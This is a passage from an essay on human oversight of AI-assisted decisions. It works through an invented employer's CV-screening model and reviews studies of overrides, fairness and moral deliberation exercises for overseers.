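The limit also has to allow for chance. If the model treated suited people in both groups alike, their monthly rates would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time, and the analyst would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Over three months, chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. But waiting three months could leave a sudden fault unnoticed, so the criterion adds the ten-point limit for a single month, which chance would exceed only about 2% of the time.

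Either limit requires someone to judge which applicants are suited without seeing the model's scores. The random sample of 50 applications suggested earlier would contain only about six suited people with career breaks, which is far too few. Judging all 1,000 would take 83 hours. If the employer cannot do this every month, it could do it for three months after each change to the model and compare only selection rates in the other months, though it might then miss a change in how the model treats suited people.

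### Fixed rules and room for judgement

A recruiter could apply this criterion without thinking, by checking the advertisement and ticking "no exception". *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) summarises the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between two ways of understanding rules. A rule can work like an algorithm, with precise steps that people carry out mechanically. It can also work like a model, which people learn from and adapt to new situations, much as a child absorbs patterns from her parents and improvises. On the second view, following a rule well includes recognising exceptions to it.

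Crafa and Scantamburlo see a paradox in much of the work on oversight. Organisations bring in a person because they want discretion, then define her job as a procedure. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) raises a similar concern about courts and public administration in the EU. Human oversight is attractive to lawmakers because it is easy to add to an existing process and to verify, as computer records can show that someone pressed the button. Koulu warns that it could become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. The employer could likewise produce 548 completed forms without its recruiters having properly considered any of the applicants.

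Fixed steps also work badly when the importance of a fact depends on the other facts. The philosopher Shelly Kagan calls the assumption that a factor has the same weight in every case the "additive fallacy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*. A three-year break from work may be irrelevant for a bookkeeper but matter a great deal for an electrician if the safety rules have changed. An employer that deducted five points for every such break would misjudge at least one of these two applicants.

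The case for fixed rules is still strong. They help the employer to treat similar applicants alike, whichever recruiter opens the file. They also give an applicant something to contest. If she knows that a break counts only when the advertisement listed recent experience as essential, she can check the advertisement and object if it did not. She can do much less if the employer writes only that, on balance, other candidates were stronger.

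Rules can also protect applicants from the overseer. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and the judges in Green's review show that discretion can be biased. Suppose recruiters may reverse any of the model's rejections if they see "good reason". If they do so for 10% of rejected applicants without career breaks but only 5% of those with one, they add about 30 people from group A and 12 from group B. The gap in selection rates grows from 12 points to about 14, even though each reversal helped an applicant.

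The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason for a careful overseer to accept such limits on herself. In his example, Ann has to make an important investment decision after a long and stressful day. She has reason not to act on her own assessment, because she is likely to get it wrong. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A tired recruiter who feels sure that an applicant "won't stay" is in a similar position, so it makes sense for the employer to decide in advance that this thought should not count.

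But a rule can also reflect prejudice. If nobody who wrote it had ever taken a career break, the employer may treat 400 people a month consistently but unfairly. Koulu describes how legal systems try to give decision-makers enough discretion to respond to circumstances and enough accountability to keep them from acting arbitrarily. She does not suggest that prejudiced rules are a reason to abandon procedure. The philosopher John Rawls argues that people can correct a judgement in light of a principle, or a principle in light of a judgement. If recruiters keep meeting applicants for whom the four-week limit produces a plainly unfair result, the employer should change the limit.

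In *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi separate setting a norm from judging a particular case under it. They would accept a departure from the rules only if it is well justified by values the group already shares. If a hard case reveals people the rule overlooked, the group revises the rule.

The employer could therefore set firm rules for the parts of the criterion where it has most reason to distrust on-the-spot judgement. Recruiters could not reject someone because she might leave, and the analyst would have to hold any batch that crosses either limit. Recruiters would still judge whether four weeks of training could restore an applicant's skills, which takes practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a particular situation. The employer could teach them with a few decided cases and the reasons for each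 decision, including the case of the woman who kept the accounts of her brother's shop.

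## Judging individual cases and giving reasons for overrides

Suppose a woman applies to the invented employer for a job as a payroll assistant. She left a payroll post in 2022 to care for her father. The model scores her 46, just below the cut-off of 50, and recommends rejection. Its summary lists no payroll work since she left. The advertisement named recent payroll experience as essential, so a recruiter has to decide whether that criterion allows the break to count against her.

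### Taking one application to a decision

The recruiter checks the facts first, because everything else depends on them. The applicant says in her covering letter that for the past year she has volunteered at a charity, running the monthly payroll for its 12 employees. The model's summary leaves this out because the software imports only paid jobs. The charity's treasurer is one of her referees, so the recruiter can confirm her claim with a phone call.

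She then asks whether the model had the information that matters in this case. It had job titles, dates and qualifications, but nothing to show whether this applicant can run a payroll under current tax rules. The recruiter should also ask what information the model might have that she lacks, since it draws on far more past applicants than she has met. If she has no information that the model lacked, and it is generally more accurate than she is, her disagreement is a weak reason to override it.

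Under the criterion, the recruiter still has to decide whether four weeks of training could restore the applicant's skills. The payroll manager thinks she would need about two weeks to learn the company's software. The break therefore cannot count against her, and the recruiter finds no other reason to reject her.

This applicant does not need an exception, because the rule already gives the right answer. An exception is justified when a case has a feature that the people who wrote the rule overlooked and that matters to the rule's purpose. Suppose the payroll manager had said eight weeks, but the applicant had already enrolled on an evening course that would finish before the job began. The four-week limit exists to contain the employer's training costs, and her course would cost the employer nothing. The recruiter would have a good case for an exception, provided he or she would make the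 same one for the next applicant in that position. A moving account of the father's illness would not justify an exception, because the illness has no bearing on training.

The recruiter also considers how the decision would affect people. A wrongful rejection would harm the applicant far more than an unnecessary interview would harm the employer. This justifies phoning the treasurer before deciding, but it does not justify interviewing someone who cannot do the work. If the employer has only six interview slots, the recruiter must also look at the file of the applicant who would lose a slot.

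She should accept the recommendation if the facts are right and the criterion supports rejection, and override it if she can name the fact or rule that makes it wrong. She should escalate the case if she cannot settle the facts, knows the applicant personally, or would in effect be making policy. Here she overrides. Since that helps only this applicant and the software will go on leaving out everyone else's voluntary work, she separately asks the head of recruitment whether unpaid work should count for every post.

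### A good reason and a poor one

A poor record of this override would read: "The score seems harsh. She comes across as committed and deserves a chance." A good one would read: "The summary omits 12 months of unpaid payroll work (letter, paragraph 2, confirmed with the treasurer). The payroll manager estimates that she would need two weeks' training, which is within the four-week limit. I would decide the same way for anyone with this experience, paid or unpaid."

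Both records lead to the same interview, but the recruiter could write the poor one about almost anybody she liked. The employer can't learn from it what the model got wrong, and it contains nothing specific for a colleague to challenge. He could challenge the good one, perhaps by pointing out that a payroll for 12 people is much simpler than one for 600.

### Three claims about oversight and fairness

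An override can be well reasoned and still belong to a pattern that is unfair. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three claims in the literature about how human oversight could make AI-assisted decisions fairer:

- People can correct the system's errors and biases, which protects against discrimination.
- People can answer for a decision, whereas an AI system cannot be legally liable.
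- People can bring empathy and attention to context, and so respond to circumstances that the system does not take into account.

Corrêa and colleagues think oversight may fail to achieve these aims, but that the extra safeguard still seems preferable from a regulator's point of view.

### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the claim about bias. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly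 favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had actually performed.

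Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair AI showed no preference for women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce the preference for Germans. The professionals were equally willing to follow either AI, but not very willing. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time.

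Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, by about the same amount whether they had a fair AI, a generic one or none. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded from the study that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The results show that people added their own biases to the AI's, but not that they made the generic AI's advice worse. They followed that advice so loosely that they probably favoured men less than the generic AI would have alone.

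The experiment also gave the professionals little information on which to base their judgement. They saw the same six attributes as the generic AI, in a table, and could not read a covering letter or telephone anyone. When they departed from the advice, they could hardly have been acting on relevant knowledge that the AI lacked. In interviews afterwards, a small group of them said that their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

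### Child-protection staff with more information than the tool

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have such knowledge. They decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to give most reports a score from 1 to 20. Staff can also read those records, and they know what the caller said. For the highest-risk families, the tool recommends investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline.

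De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied whether staff noticed when a technical fault temporarily caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong data. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged for investigation by default, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases displayed with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15% of the others, which suggests that staff were often right to worry.

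De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could see the original records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Because they studied past decisions, they cannot tell which of these mattered. They also define a mistaken score as one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct data. The study is therefore good evidence that people can notice faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that is working properly.

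*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the same tool would have made alone. It reported that staff cut the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county supplied corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). In the new figures, the tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using it selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

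The finding about race held after the correction, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. The tool alone had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it, and now seemed 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

In interviews, staff said they looked at each family's situation as a whole. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a co-author's account from GroupLens, describes a worker who checked criminal records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. She disregarded a prison term from ten years earlier because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today". She explained why a particular fact did not matter to the decision, and the employer should want the same kind of reason from its recruiters.

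But the tool never decided alone, so the comparison assumes that it would have selected every child with a score of 15 or more. A different cut-off would have given a different gap. In the corrected figures, the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool and 7.1 points afterwards, so staff may have reduced the tool's disparity largely by continuing to decide much as they had before.

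### Later studies of child protection

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared real decisions made with and without a tool, using Allegheny County's records from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The researchers estimated that the gap was still 8.8 to 10.5 points between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Introducing the tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

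*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for only some of the reported families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the teams investigated about as many families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it freed them to discuss how a family's circumstances had changed, and the gains came mainly from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because the law and practical constraints ruled out a trial group with no human decision-maker. Disparities between groups of children also appeared to shrink, but the estimates were not statistically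 significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

Together these studies suggest that people and a tool can each correct some of the other's unfairness when people have relevant information that the tool lacks. Without such information, as in the Commission's experiment, people's overrides mostly express their own preferences. But people can still override unfairly when they have extra information, as the judges in Green's review did.

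### Answering for decisions and understanding people

None of these studies tested whether oversight makes anyone more accountable. Corrêa and colleagues doubt that the AI Act does enough to ensure accountability. The provider decides which oversight measures a system needs, often without knowing where a customer will use it, and the Act does not require provider and customer to cooperate before use begins. The overseer is the weakest link in this chain and may carry too much of the burden. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Naming a person on a rejection does little to help the applicant if that person will defend whatever policy produced it.

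To illustrate empathy, Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who speaks to a failing student, learns that he is caring for his siblings, and gives him more time. Attention to context can change decisions, as it did in Allegheny County, but the worker there who set aside an old prison term did not need to share anyone's feelings to do so. Empathy may prompt a recruiter to ask about an applicant's circumstances, but it can also lead her to favour some people over others. In the Commission's experiment, Germans and Italians each said they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and a recruiter may likewise find it easier to imagine the life of someone like herself.

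### Why one freedom admits both knowledge and prejudice

An overseer can use information missing from the model's inputs only if she may override its output for reasons that nobody listed in advance. That freedom also lets her act on prejudice. In hiring, she might override the model because an applicant ran a charity's payroll or because the applicant "wouldn't fit in here", and the software would record both simply as overrides. The employer could restrict her to a fixed menu of reasons, but it would probably not include voluntary payroll work.

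The employer's criterion sets some limits even without a complete list of reasons. Corrêa and colleagues describe a similar approach in a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on automated screening of airline passengers. The ruling requires member states to give the officials who review individual cases "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support".

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, argue that letting the model decide, with no freedom to override it, would lose human judgement, which calculation cannot replace. They distinguish judgement from "reckoning", the rule-driven processing of data that computers do. Reckoning treats data as facts and takes its values as fixed from the start, whereas judgement includes asking whether the data describe the situation properly and which values matter in it. Judgement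 also requires imagination and empathy.

Moser and colleagues also argue that decisions shape morality as well as express it. When people find a satisfactory way to deal with a new conflict, their solution gradually becomes a norm. If the head of recruitment decides that unpaid work counts as experience, she changes what the employer thinks it owes to people who have been carers. A model trained on past decisions would apply the old view to each new applicant. Moser and colleagues fear that people who come to mistake reckoning for judgement will stop arguing about such conflicts, and that their morality will become poorer.

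One objection is that human judgement is inconsistent. Two recruiters may treat the same application differently, and so may one recruiter on different days. An applicant who loses a job this way has good reason to complain, and a fixed model would at least give identical files identical scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial disparities varied less between workers after Allegheny County introduced its tool, which suggests that calculation can make people more consistent.

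Moser and colleagues' argument does not answer this objection, because it shows that somebody must decide what should count, not that people decide individual cases well. Their account of what computers can do is also open to dispute, since they wrote before language models that can discuss the competing values in a case came into wide use. But inconsistency is not a sufficient reason to hand the decision to software. The employer's software consistently left out voluntary work, and this consistency made the error worse because it affected everyone who had done any. The employer can reasonably let people decide what counts and use calculation to check whether they apply their answers evenly.

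### Safeguards on discretion

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations should oversee the overrides themselves. The employer can do this in several ways, each of which misses something that another could reveal.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Overrides that rest on no fact anyone can check | A respectable reason that hides a prejudice |
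| Second reader | A fact or assumption that one recruiter got wrong | Prejudices that both readers share |
| Comparing like cases | Different treatment of similar applicants | A rule that treats all of them badly |
| File of past decisions | Unexplained departures from earlier practice | Early mistakes that later recruiters copy |
| Appeal by the applicant | Facts that nobody at the employer knew | Errors affecting people who do not appeal |

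Writing down reasons for overrides takes little time. If recruiters override 60 of the 548 rejections that the retrained model recommends in a month, and each note takes three minutes, they spend three hours on notes. But Moser and colleagues point out that people often justify decisions only after they have made them. A recruiter who liked an applicant because they went to the same school could search the file for a better reason to write down.

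If only overrides require a note, agreeing with the model is also easier than overriding it. Similarly, Allegheny County staff need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation that the tool recommends by default, but not to go ahead with one. The employer could correct the imbalance in its own process by asking recruiters to give reasons for a random 60 of the 488 model's rejections they accept.

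A second reader would add about five hours of work a month, for 60 files at five minutes each. Grimon and Mills found that their tool improved equity more in larger teams, which is some support for involving more people. But the county did not assign staff to teams at random, so something else about the larger teams might explain the difference. The employer could reserve second readings for overrides based on an impression of the applicant, since a colleague can usually check a fact such as a date in seconds.

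Comparing similar cases is the best test for a prejudice that recruiters would never write down. Suppose that in one month, among applicants for office jobs who scored between 40 and 49, recruiters overrode the rejections of 12 of 60 people without a career break (20%) and 4 of 40 people with one (10%). A difference of this size could easily be chance, but if the same rates continued for six months, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The analyst could then compare similar files and ask the recruiters why one applicant got an interview and the other did not.

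With a file of past decisions, a recruiter can make such comparisons while she is still deciding. She can look up how a colleague treated voluntary work last spring, and either follow that decision or explain why this case is different. Each entry should include the date and the reason for the decision. The head of recruitment should be able to mark an entry as wrong, so that the first recruiter to meet a problem doesn't settle it for everyone who comes later.

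The other safeguards rely on what the employer already has in its files, whereas an appeal can add new information. If the payroll applicant had left the charity out of her covering letter, for example, an appeal might have been the employer's only chance to hear about it. An appeal works only if the rejection letter gives the real reason and explains how to object, and if someone other than the original recruiter hears the objection. Confident applicants are probably more likely to appeal, so the employer should not treat a lack of appeals as evidence that its decisions are fair.

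## Practising moral judgement in structured exercises

Written reasons, second readers and appeals check a recruiter's judgement after she has used it, but do little to help her judge well. In the payroll case, for example, the recruiter had to see that unpaid work might matter. Some philosophers think people acquire this ability mainly through practice, and a few researchers have designed exercises for people who oversee AI.

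### Why judgement might need practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), argues that a good future will take better people as well as better technology. She draws on Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha, and proposes that people deliberately cultivate "technomoral virtues", which are skills and strengths of character suited to a life that technology keeps changing. Graeff (2024), in *Technology and the Virtues book review*, lists twelve, including honesty, humility, courage, care and, last, technomoral wisdom, which is Vallor's version of practical wisdom.

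According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Technology and the Virtues*, she thinks new technology makes the future so hard to foresee that neither predicting consequences nor writing moral rules can guide people very far. She argues that they also need the flexibility and sensitivity of practical wisdom. The payroll case was a small example of this unpredictability, since whoever set up the employer's software probably never thought of voluntary work.

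Much of this wisdom consists of noticing what is morally relevant, which Vallor calls moral attention. A rule about career breaks won't help a recruiter who sees a gap in a CV and doesn't wonder what the applicant was doing. Vallor thinks people learn to notice such things gradually, through habit. Crafa and Scantamburlo build on her work and conclude that people should practise moral judgement regularly, so a single afternoon of ethics training would probably change little.

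The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Vallor sometimes exaggerates what is new, since technology has always shaped how people live. If so, the employer could train recruiters with ordinary hiring cases as well as cases about AI. A more serious worry is that practice might make recruiters more fluent without making them wiser. Practice usually improves a skill when people find out whether they were right. A radiologist may learn a week later that she missed a bleed, but a recruiter gets no such correction to her view of fairness. The exercises described below partly fill this gap with the reactions of other people, who may be mistaken too.

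Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, criticise current regulation for assuming that people can already oversee AI and offering no way to develop the ability. They propose teaching it at school, in professional training and throughout adult life, partly through realistic scenarios and group deliberation. They claim that this would be cheaper and last longer than constantly revising external controls, but they give no supporting data. Education could not replace those controls, because even a wise recruiter needs time to read each file.

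### Three questions to practise

Scantamburlo and colleagues designed their moral exercises around three abilities. The "moral compass" is an inner sense of good and harm that helps people recognise which values are at stake. The "universal moral ruler", which they take from Kant, tests whether an action would be acceptable if everyone followed it as a rule. Prudence, their word for practical wisdom, helps people apply a rule to a particular person after consulting others.

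To practise using the compass, a small group of colleagues reflect privately, then draw up a shared list of values or possible harms. To practise using the ruler, the group decides what to do in one case, states the rule behind its decision and asks whether that rule would always fit its shared values. For example, doctors might discuss an AI tool's 90% unfavourable diagnosis. They could begin with the rule "tell the truth", then consider also telling the patient that the diagnosis came from an AI tool. They might later decide to mention the tool only if the doctor fully agrees with its diagnosis.

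The exercise in prudence tests such a rule on a hard case. Suppose the patient is so fragile that hearing every detail could harm her recovery. The group consults other doctors and her family, then decides whether the rule still serves her. The employer's staff could use all three exercises in turn, first agreeing what they owe to people who have been carers, then drafting a rule about unpaid work, and finally looking for an applicant whom the rule would treat badly.

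In their later paper, Crafa and Scantamburlo describe three "pillars" for designing a session. The first is personal commitment, which means participants examine their own thoughts and speak as citizens and professionals, not only as technical experts. The second is relational understanding, which they reach by listening closely to each other and considering everyone the decision affects. The third is a method for developing practical wisdom that is structured enough to keep the conversation fair and flexible enough to suit different questions.

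The approach comes from monastic communities of the first millennium. These small groups had to make decisions together even though their members differed in outlook and rank. They did this through "discernment", paying attention to their own thoughts and feelings and to what others said. But monks shared a faith and expected to live together for years. Colleagues at a company may share much less, so the approach's long history is only weak evidence that it will work for them.

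### A session on the screening model

After the payroll case, the recruiter asked the head of recruitment whether unpaid work should count for every post. Suppose the employer holds a moral exercise on this question. Nine people attend: three recruiters, the analyst, the compliance officer, the payroll manager, the head of recruitment and two employees who have taken career breaks. The steps below come from Crafa and Scantamburlo's full session, but the participants, their views and most of the timings are invented.

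A moderator spends 20 minutes introducing the proposal and the method. She asks people to draw on their experience of work and not to worry about technical knowledge. Their task is to identify risks in the proposal and recommend ways to reduce them.

Everyone then writes alone, by hand, for ten minutes about risks and ten about recommendations, and picks the risk and the recommendation that seem most important. The worksheet has room for only 500 to 800 characters per answer. The limits on space and time discourage people from polishing their answers or trying to cover everything. Because everyone writes before anyone speaks, nobody can simply agree with the head of recruitment.

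One recruiter writes that applicants could invent voluntary work that nobody can check. The analyst points out that the model has never had information about unpaid work, so its scores for these applicants may be unreliable. An employee who once cared for her mother writes that counting voluntary work helps carers who had free evenings, but she had none.

The next step is a half-hour reading round. People sit in a circle and take turns reading out what they wrote, without explaining it. The others don't comment, but write down what they hear, following the speaker's words as closely as they can. Because they can't reply, they have less reason to spend the time preparing an answer.

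Over the next 20 minutes, each person rereads these notes, chooses one recommendation made by someone else and reads it aloud, again without comment. The moderator collects everyone's own recommendations and the ones they chose from others, and shows both lists on a screen.

After a 15-minute break, everyone spends ten minutes reviewing the lists alone. They note the two most common recommendations, plus one isolated idea from another person that the group should not lose. If six people write about checking references and only the woman who had no free evenings writes about carers without spare time, choosing just the most common ideas would leave hers out.

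The participants then spend 40 minutes in groups of three. Each group reports the two recommendations its members most agree on and writes a third, which can combine several ideas or develop a neglected one. In the final 25 minutes, the groups read out their shortlists, and the moderator ranks the recommendations by how many groups proposed them.

Suppose all three groups want the application form to ask about relevant unpaid work, and two want recruiters to confirm it with a referee. Only one recommends not penalising applicants who did no voluntary work while caring for someone. This recommendation ranks last but may be the most important, because without it the new rule would favour carers who had help at home. The head of recruitment should therefore read the reasons as well as the ranking before she decides. The session takes three hours and uses 27 hours of staff time, not counting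 the moderator's.

### What happened in three pilots

Crafa and Scantamburlo tried the method with three groups in 2024, but only one completed every step. That group, 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, met for four hours in Milan. They discussed a virtual assistant, then on trial with 11 managers, that would answer staff questions about the company's policies, projects and teams. Participants worried that it would give conflicting answers from outdated files, or that colleagues would talk to each other less. They largely agreed that a committee drawn from several disciplines should monitor its quality, but differed on what quality meant. The company used a report of the results to help develop the tool further.

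In a questionnaire, these participants gave the session high marks out of 5:

- 4.8 for how comfortable they felt
- 4.2 for how far it had stimulated ethical reflection
- 5.0 for the statement that practising their moral abilities is useful in their profession
- 4.8 for the usefulness of the activity and its recommendations

The lowest mark was for ethical reflection, the main purpose of the session, though 4.2 is still high. Some participants wanted more time for group discussion, even with four hours. Many found it hard to record what others said and wrote summaries instead. Although everyone knew English, people tended to switch to Italian when they shared personal views. An employer with staff in several countries should therefore let staff use the language they find easiest.

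The group included people at different levels of the company. Some felt the reading rounds put everyone on an equal footing, while others were uneasy about having people of higher rank in the room. One person suggested making the answers anonymous. At the invented employer, a recruiter might not write that her speed bonus discourages her from checking dates if the manager who set the bonus is sitting opposite her. To avoid this, the moderator could read out unsigned notes, or the manager could stay away until the group has finished its list.

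The choice of scenario also affected how people took part. Twenty participants at an AI ethics workshop in Germany spent 90 minutes on a scenario about a fictional university's AI tutor. They often used stock phrases such as "human in the loop", and Crafa and Scantamburlo suggest the problem may have felt abstract to them. But researchers may use these phrases because they are standard in their field. One participant thought the method was too elaborate for simple questions, where asking people for their preferences would be enough.

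The third group, 15 students at a German university, spent a 90-minute class discussing a chatbot for students. They wrote more personally. Some liked the idea of asking it questions they would find difficult to ask a person, while others feared it would reduce their chances to make friends. One student would have prioritised sustainability if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. The student may have learned from the others or simply gone along with them.

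The workshop and the class both skipped the small-group stage, in which people look for isolated views. That stage might have reassured the workshop participants who worried that minority opinions would disappear. Crafa and Scantamburlo say that "elaborating insights" helped both groups see where they agreed and what they had missed, but they use that name for the small-group stage, which neither group did.

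The pilots show that people take part willingly and can produce recommendations that a company finds useful, but they are very weak evidence that the exercises improve oversight. They had no comparison group, so an ordinary well-run meeting might have done as well. Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions and analysed the results themselves. Only the company's staff filled in the questionnaire, and nobody checked whether participants made better decisions about AI outputs afterwards.

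### When a good process gives a bad answer

Some participants asked what would guarantee the "moral correctness" of their recommendations, since the moderators had not told them what was good or evil. Crafa and Scantamburlo answer that moral decisions can hardly be called correct or incorrect, but that people can describe what makes a decision process good.

This answer gives up too much. If nine colleagues listened carefully to each other and then agreed to reject everyone who had ever looked after a parent, their decision would still be wrong. Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that a group of doctors might adopt a rule of mentioning the AI tool only when they fully agree with it. This rule is also doubtful, because a patient may most want to know about the tool when her doctor disagrees with it. A group of doctors could easily miss this.

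A good process makes a conclusion more trustworthy but doesn't prove it right. Private notes make it harder for people to copy the most senior person present. The reading round brings out facts that only one person knew, and looking for isolated views makes it harder for the majority to ignore those facts when they are inconvenient. A recommendation that holds up through these steps deserves more trust than a manager's first thought. How much more depends on who took part, because agreement is weaker evidence when people share a blind spot.

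The employer should therefore check the group's recommendation in other ways before adopting it. The compliance officer can check whether it is lawful, and the analyst can estimate how many applicants it would help or harm. The employer should also consult the people it would disadvantage. If any of them raises a consideration the group overlooked, the employer should reopen the question, however well the session went.

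### Discussing one real case

Hospitals have more experience with a related method, moral case deliberation. *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings* (Haan, van Gurp and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a meeting in which health professionals reflect together on a concrete moral question. A facilitator, often an ethicist, leads them through a set method of conversation but doesn't tell them what to do. The professionals can question and answer each other throughout, unlike participants in a reading round.

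*Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025) describes a Swedish version with five steps. Participants in turn tell the story of the case, reflect on the emotions involved, say exactly what the dilemma is, look at it from different perspectives, and consider their options and the arguments for each.

The employer could have used these steps for the payroll applicant. The recruiter might describe the file and admit that she felt irritated with the model and a little guilty about the covering letters she had only skimmed. The group might then define the dilemma as a conflict between giving this woman credit for her unpaid work and being fair to applicants whom nobody had asked about theirs. After hearing from the payroll manager, the group could decide to interview the applicant and ask similar applicants the same question. The one-hour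 session would take six hours of staff time if six people attended.

Participants generally like these meetings. A study summarised in *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* collected 220 questionnaires from 50 deliberations at a psychiatric hospital, and participants rated the deliberations very useful. Haan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found reports that professionals felt relieved and more confident, and understood their colleagues better. Some participants reported frustration or no change. The reviewers found only limited evidence of better care for patients, mostly from staff describing their own experience, and they did not screen the studies for quality.

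People may value such meetings without handling moral problems any better. The review includes two studies of ethics rounds, a similar kind of meeting, by the same Swedish team. Psychiatric staff interviewed for one study said they appreciated the rounds, but in the other, which had a control group, the rounds did not improve how staff handled ethical issues. The high marks from the Milan pilot are therefore weak evidence that its participants became better at moral judgement.

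In a more rigorous test, Brännström and colleagues randomly assigned five wards at a university hospital to hold a one-hour ethics meeting each month for six months, and four wards to hold none. The facilitators were ward staff who had basic ethics training and received another half-day of training on the method. Fifty-eight people completed all three questionnaires. The two groups did not differ significantly in total moral distress, meaning the frustration, guilt and anger people feel when something prevents them from acting on their values.

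Staff on the wards with meetings did rate the ethical climate higher. On a 60-point scale, their average rose from 41.0 to 43.9, while the control wards' average fell from 39.2 to 36.8. But this result is uncertain. Almost half of the increase in the gap came from the fall in the control wards, and the difference at six months was not quite statistically significant. Staff knew which group they were in, and the pandemic disrupted the wards. The researchers randomised whole wards but appear to have treated individual staff as independent in the analysis, which can make a chance difference seem more convincing.

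The result for distress makes sense for overseers too, since discussing an unfair rejection doesn't give a recruiter the power to stop it.

People whose job is to oversee others have also tried deliberation. In *Evaluation of moral case deliberation at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate*, Seekles, Widdershoven and colleagues (2016) describe a pilot with the inspectorate's staff. They noted that regulators' employees regularly face moral problems, yet nobody had studied this kind of ethics support for them. An inspector deciding whether a hospital's lapse deserves a penalty is in much the same position as a compliance officer deciding whether to stop the screening model.

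### Ethicists in the team and written checklists

An employer could also place an ethicist in the team that buys, adjusts and oversees the model. She would attend its meetings, examine planned changes and raise moral questions while they are still easy to act on. For example, before anyone uses the software, she might ask why it imports only paid jobs. Spending one day a week with the team would take her about 32 hours a month.

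The employer would have to decide whether the ethicist gives advice or helps others to think. Haan and colleagues describe both roles in hospitals. In clinical ethics consultation, which is more common in the United States, the ethicist usually advises as an expert, although people dispute what her expertise consists of. In moral case deliberation, she only guides the conversation. Haan and colleagues did not analyse studies of expert advice, so their review can't show which role works better. An adviser can answer a question faster, but recruiters may then leave moral questions to her and notice fewer themselves. She could also find some questions hard to raise because the company pays her salary.

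Checklists take much less time. Before each change to the model, someone answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether recruiters can see covering letters and whether anyone has compared the results for the two groups. An impact assessment takes longer. The team lists the people the system could affect, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and writes down what it will do about each one. Both work best for problems someone has already thought of, though the employer can add a question whenever a case reveals a new problem.

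A written tool can also be too long for people to use. Care homes tried an ethics toolkit for decisions about isolating residents with dementia. *Implementation of the Dementia Isolation Toolkit in long-term care improves awareness* reports that the toolkit made staff more aware of the issues but did not reduce their moral distress. The care-planning form was too long, and staff did not engage much with the written ethical guidance. The toolkit's developers then created a shorter form and a brief stand-up meeting about a single difficult situation. An AI checklist may work differently, but it would be wise to keep it short and have people discuss the difficult answers.

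### Whether codes and courses change decisions
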